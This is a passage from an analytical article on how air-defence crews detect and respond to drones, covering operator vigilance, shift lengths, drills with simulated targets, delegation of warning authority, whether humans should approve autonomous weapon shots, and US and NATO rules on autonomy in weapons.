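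A radar error of two degrees points the camera about 350 metres off target at a range of 10 km. A zoomed-in camera with a one-degree view covers only 175 metres at that range, so it must search. Checking 500 harmless tracks a day for 30 seconds each would also occupy the camera for more than four hours. At Tower 22, an automatic camera would have turned away from a landing that the crew had reason to watch. A second camera reserved for unknown tracks would avoid that conflict, but it would have to be bought and maintained.

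### Shifts, staffing and drills

The Army cut Tower 22's night shift from 12 hours to eight, assigned more leaders to the base and conducted more training, according to Stars and Stripes. The Army does not appear to have published any results. Industrial data suggest that shorter shifts should help. Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker estimated in a 2003 review that accident risk was about a quarter higher on 12-hour shifts than on eight-hour ones. But accidents at work are a loose guide to how quickly someone notices a radar track. Eight-hour shifts also require three crews a day instead of two.

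Eight hours is still far longer than the half-hour in which vigilance declines most. In Mackworth's experiments, men who alternated half an hour on watch with half an hour off maintained their initial performance. Two operators could rotate between the radar and other work in the same way. But changing operators every 30 minutes would mean 48 handovers a day, and information can be lost at each one. A few minutes of overlap would reduce that loss.

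A second operator also shortens the queue, but at a small base the larger benefit may be that the two can divide the work by role, with one watching every unknown track while the other tracks a returning friendly drone.

Crews can practise dividing the work. In a 1999 study, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained teams of naval officers to recognise rising stress and change how they coordinated. In one version, the leader also gave short, regular summaries of the situation. Trained teams performed better in simulated combat scenarios. The summaries take up the leader's time and everyone's attention, so they need to be very short.

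Drills that use only working equipment give crews no practice at handling failures, which is where they need it most. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey had participants supervise an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. Participants who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, though still not completely. Related work by the same group suggests that the benefit is limited to the type of failure experienced, since people who had experienced missed alarms became more careful about alarms but not about diagnoses. A crew that has practised with a radar that misses drones may therefore still trust a wrong label, so trainers need to include both kinds of failure, as well as mode errors.

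Exercises are occasional, but software can insert simulated drones into an ordinary watch. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching simulated baggage missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. In a 2007 follow-up, short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses in the quiet periods between them.

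At the illustrative site, 1.9% of alerts are real. Adding enough simulated drones to trigger about three extra alerts a day would raise the share of alerts that deserve a response to 39%. In one earlier experiment, people mostly responded quickly at that level. Checking the extra alerts would take less than five minutes a day.

An operator may dismiss a real drone as another test. To prevent this, the software should reveal that a track was simulated only after the operator has responded. It must also end the test before the siren sounds or a weapon fires, and withdraw the simulated track if a real unknown track appears. No trial at a military base seems to have established whether operators tested this way respond faster to real drones.

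### Who may give the order

A standing order might have settled the Tower 22 crew's doubts about their authority, which more radar training would not have done. The order would have required anyone on watch to sound the siren if an unknown track came inside a set distance and was still closing, and it would have ruled out punishment for any false alarm that met those conditions.

In the worked example, if getting an officer's approval takes 60 seconds, the share of late warnings rises from 19% to 39%. Delegating the warning to junior staff removes that increase. These figures are calculated, and no experiment appears to have measured how much time delegation saves in air defence. Delegation also leads to more false warnings, because junior staff who have a clear trigger will act on it.

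Some decisions have to stay with a senior officer, who may be asleep or on another call. A named deputy can take over if the officer does not answer within, say, 15 seconds. If each answers nine calls in ten, adding the deputy reduces the chance that no one answers from 10% to 1%. This assumes that their missed calls are unrelated, which would not be true if both relied on the same telephone line and it broke.

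A time limit can also shorten the delay when no one makes a decision. If the duty officers at Rēzekne had agreed to send their warning after five minutes unless someone cancelled it, residents would have received it at about 3:44, roughly 34 minutes before the second drone struck.

Delegating the authority to shoot also saves time but is far riskier, as the loss of the Tornado showed. Commanders can reduce the risk by delegating that authority only for a particular area and time, such as a stretch of empty desert when no friendly aircraft are due. Keeping such limits current takes staff work and good communications, which the Patriot battery in that case lacked.

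Getting equipment to crews involves the same trade-off. According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon's September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone equipment allows interim approvals when tests suggest low or manageable risk, so crews may receive a system before the longer-term paperwork is finished. It also sets a 10-day target for legal reviews of weapons and requires officials to sign an explanation for any request they reject. But under the memorandum, a delivery counts as a success only if operators have the staff, training and permissions to use the system lawfully and safely.

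### Should a person still check every shot?

If software classifies targets more reliably than people, a human check may add delay and mistakes without adding safety. The revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026 warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reported. Researchers at CSIS argue that people cannot process enough data or decide fast enough for fighting with large numbers of drones. They note that one Ukrainian or Russian strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, can occupy three to six people. Their evidence comes mainly from attacks, not from the defence of bases, and they want the US military to test autonomy in its own exercises before relying on it.

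The argument also has a humanitarian version. A 2018 US government white paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, claims that automated identification and engagement can hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

The value of a human check depends on how many of the proposed targets are hostile, as well as on the software's accuracy. Suppose a person stops half of the wrong shots but approves 5% of the right ones too late. In a barrage where 990 of 1,000 proposed targets are hostile missiles, the check prevents five wrong shots and lets about 50 missiles through. On a peacetime border where only 20 of the 1,000 are hostile, the same operator using the same software prevents 490 wrong shots and lets one drone through. Removing the check could save lives in the barrage but would be reckless on the border.

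International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A classifier might recognise a Geran-2 better than any pilot but still be unable to judge whether the wreckage would fall on an apartment block. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit. A commander can make some of these judgements in advance by restricting where and when the weapon may fire, which is easier over open sea than beside a city like Galați.

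At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pushed for quickly adopting new binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and because the talks require consensus, the participants agreed only to keep talking for two more years. The Red Cross wants a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. Such a ban would still allow systems that shoot down uncrewed drones, where the argument that autonomy is needed for speed is most persuasive.

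If nobody approved a wrong shot, it may also be unclear who is accountable for it. Requiring an operator's approval does not necessarily solve this, because an operator who approves everything the computer proposes takes the blame without controlling the outcome. Hawley makes a similar point about Patriot. Making a named commander responsible for switching the system on and for its operating limits would give that responsibility to someone with time to think.

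Deception is a harder problem, because a classifier that is reliable in tests may not be reliable against an enemy who has studied it. That enemy could build a drone that the classifier mistakes for a bird, or fly decoys that draw fire towards a friendly aircraft's route. People can be fooled too, but not always by the same tricks, so a person with independent evidence can catch some of what fools the software. If every base uses the same classifier, a trick that works once may work everywhere until someone updates the classifier.

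Very rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. In 2003, Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,000 coalition flights. To be 95% confident that a new system does better, testers would need about 60,000 friendly tracks without a mistake. They could collect these safely by running the software on live traffic with the weapon disconnected. At 500 tracks a day, this would take four months, but ordinary traffic would not include the broken transponders, crowded frequencies and interference of a war.

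None of these replies shows that people handle rare failures well, and experiments suggest that they handle them badly when automation has already chosen the action. There is a good case for keeping the human check when the operator has time to consult a camera, a pilot or another radar, but a poor one when the operator can see only the data the computer has already used.

### What the rules require

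The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to use the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. The policy therefore does not require a person to approve each shot.

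Several provisions relate directly to slow or mistaken intervention. The display must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. Such a display might have prevented the shot that followed "Bring your launchers to ready". If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area, it must stop or request more input from the operator. The armed services must test weapons against adaptive adversaries, design any AI in the weapons to resist spoofing, and certify that operators have been trained. The policy section does not specify how many seconds an operator should be given to intervene.

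New autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement when there is an urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they engage only objects such as drones and missiles, though they still go through ordinary testing and legal review. The exemption speeds up the fielding of weapons that have the least time to respond, but Patriot in automatic mode had much the same role.

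The directive covers weapons but not unarmed systems. A radar display that shows an unlabelled track, or a siren that sounds only after a track is classified, is exempt unless it is part of a weapon. Full compliance with the directive would not by itself have produced a warning at Tower 22.

The 2023 text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, although an unpublished revision is possible. US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

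Congress may write some requirements into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft that would require a way to intervene in or terminate an autonomous weapon's operation, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither version was law when Liang wrote in summer 2026.

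NATO's wording is similarly flexible. Its principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight". Under either wording, an ally could let a system fire automatically at missiles but require a pilot to identify a slow drone by eye.

### Recording whether responses improve

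A force can find out whether any of these remedies works by recording four figures before and after it makes the change.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From a track's first appearance on the display to the operator's first response to it | Leaves out tracks that nobody noticed |
| Time to verify | From that response to a recorded judgement | Rewards quick guesses |
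| Late-response rate | Share of real and simulated threats for which the intervention came too late or never | Does not show which step lost the time |
| False-warning rate | Warnings per week with no threat behind them | Falls to zero if nobody ever warns |

The false-warning rate is most useful alongside a count of how many people took shelter, which would give the missing estimate of d. Each record should also note whether the judgement was correct and whether the action worked, because the crew of the *Manawanui* acted quickly and made things worse.

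Small exercises cannot establish how often responses are late. If the true rate is 19%, a run of 20 tests could easily produce anywhere from one to seven late responses. With 200 tests, the estimate would usually fall within about five percentage points of the true rate. A base that simulated three drones a day would reach 200 tests in about ten weeks.

Whether armed forces will collect such data is uncertain. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten projects are too few to represent the rest.

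The Senate draft that Liang describes would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses may be the most valuable part, because when an operator catches a wrong label or mode within seconds, others can currently learn little from it.
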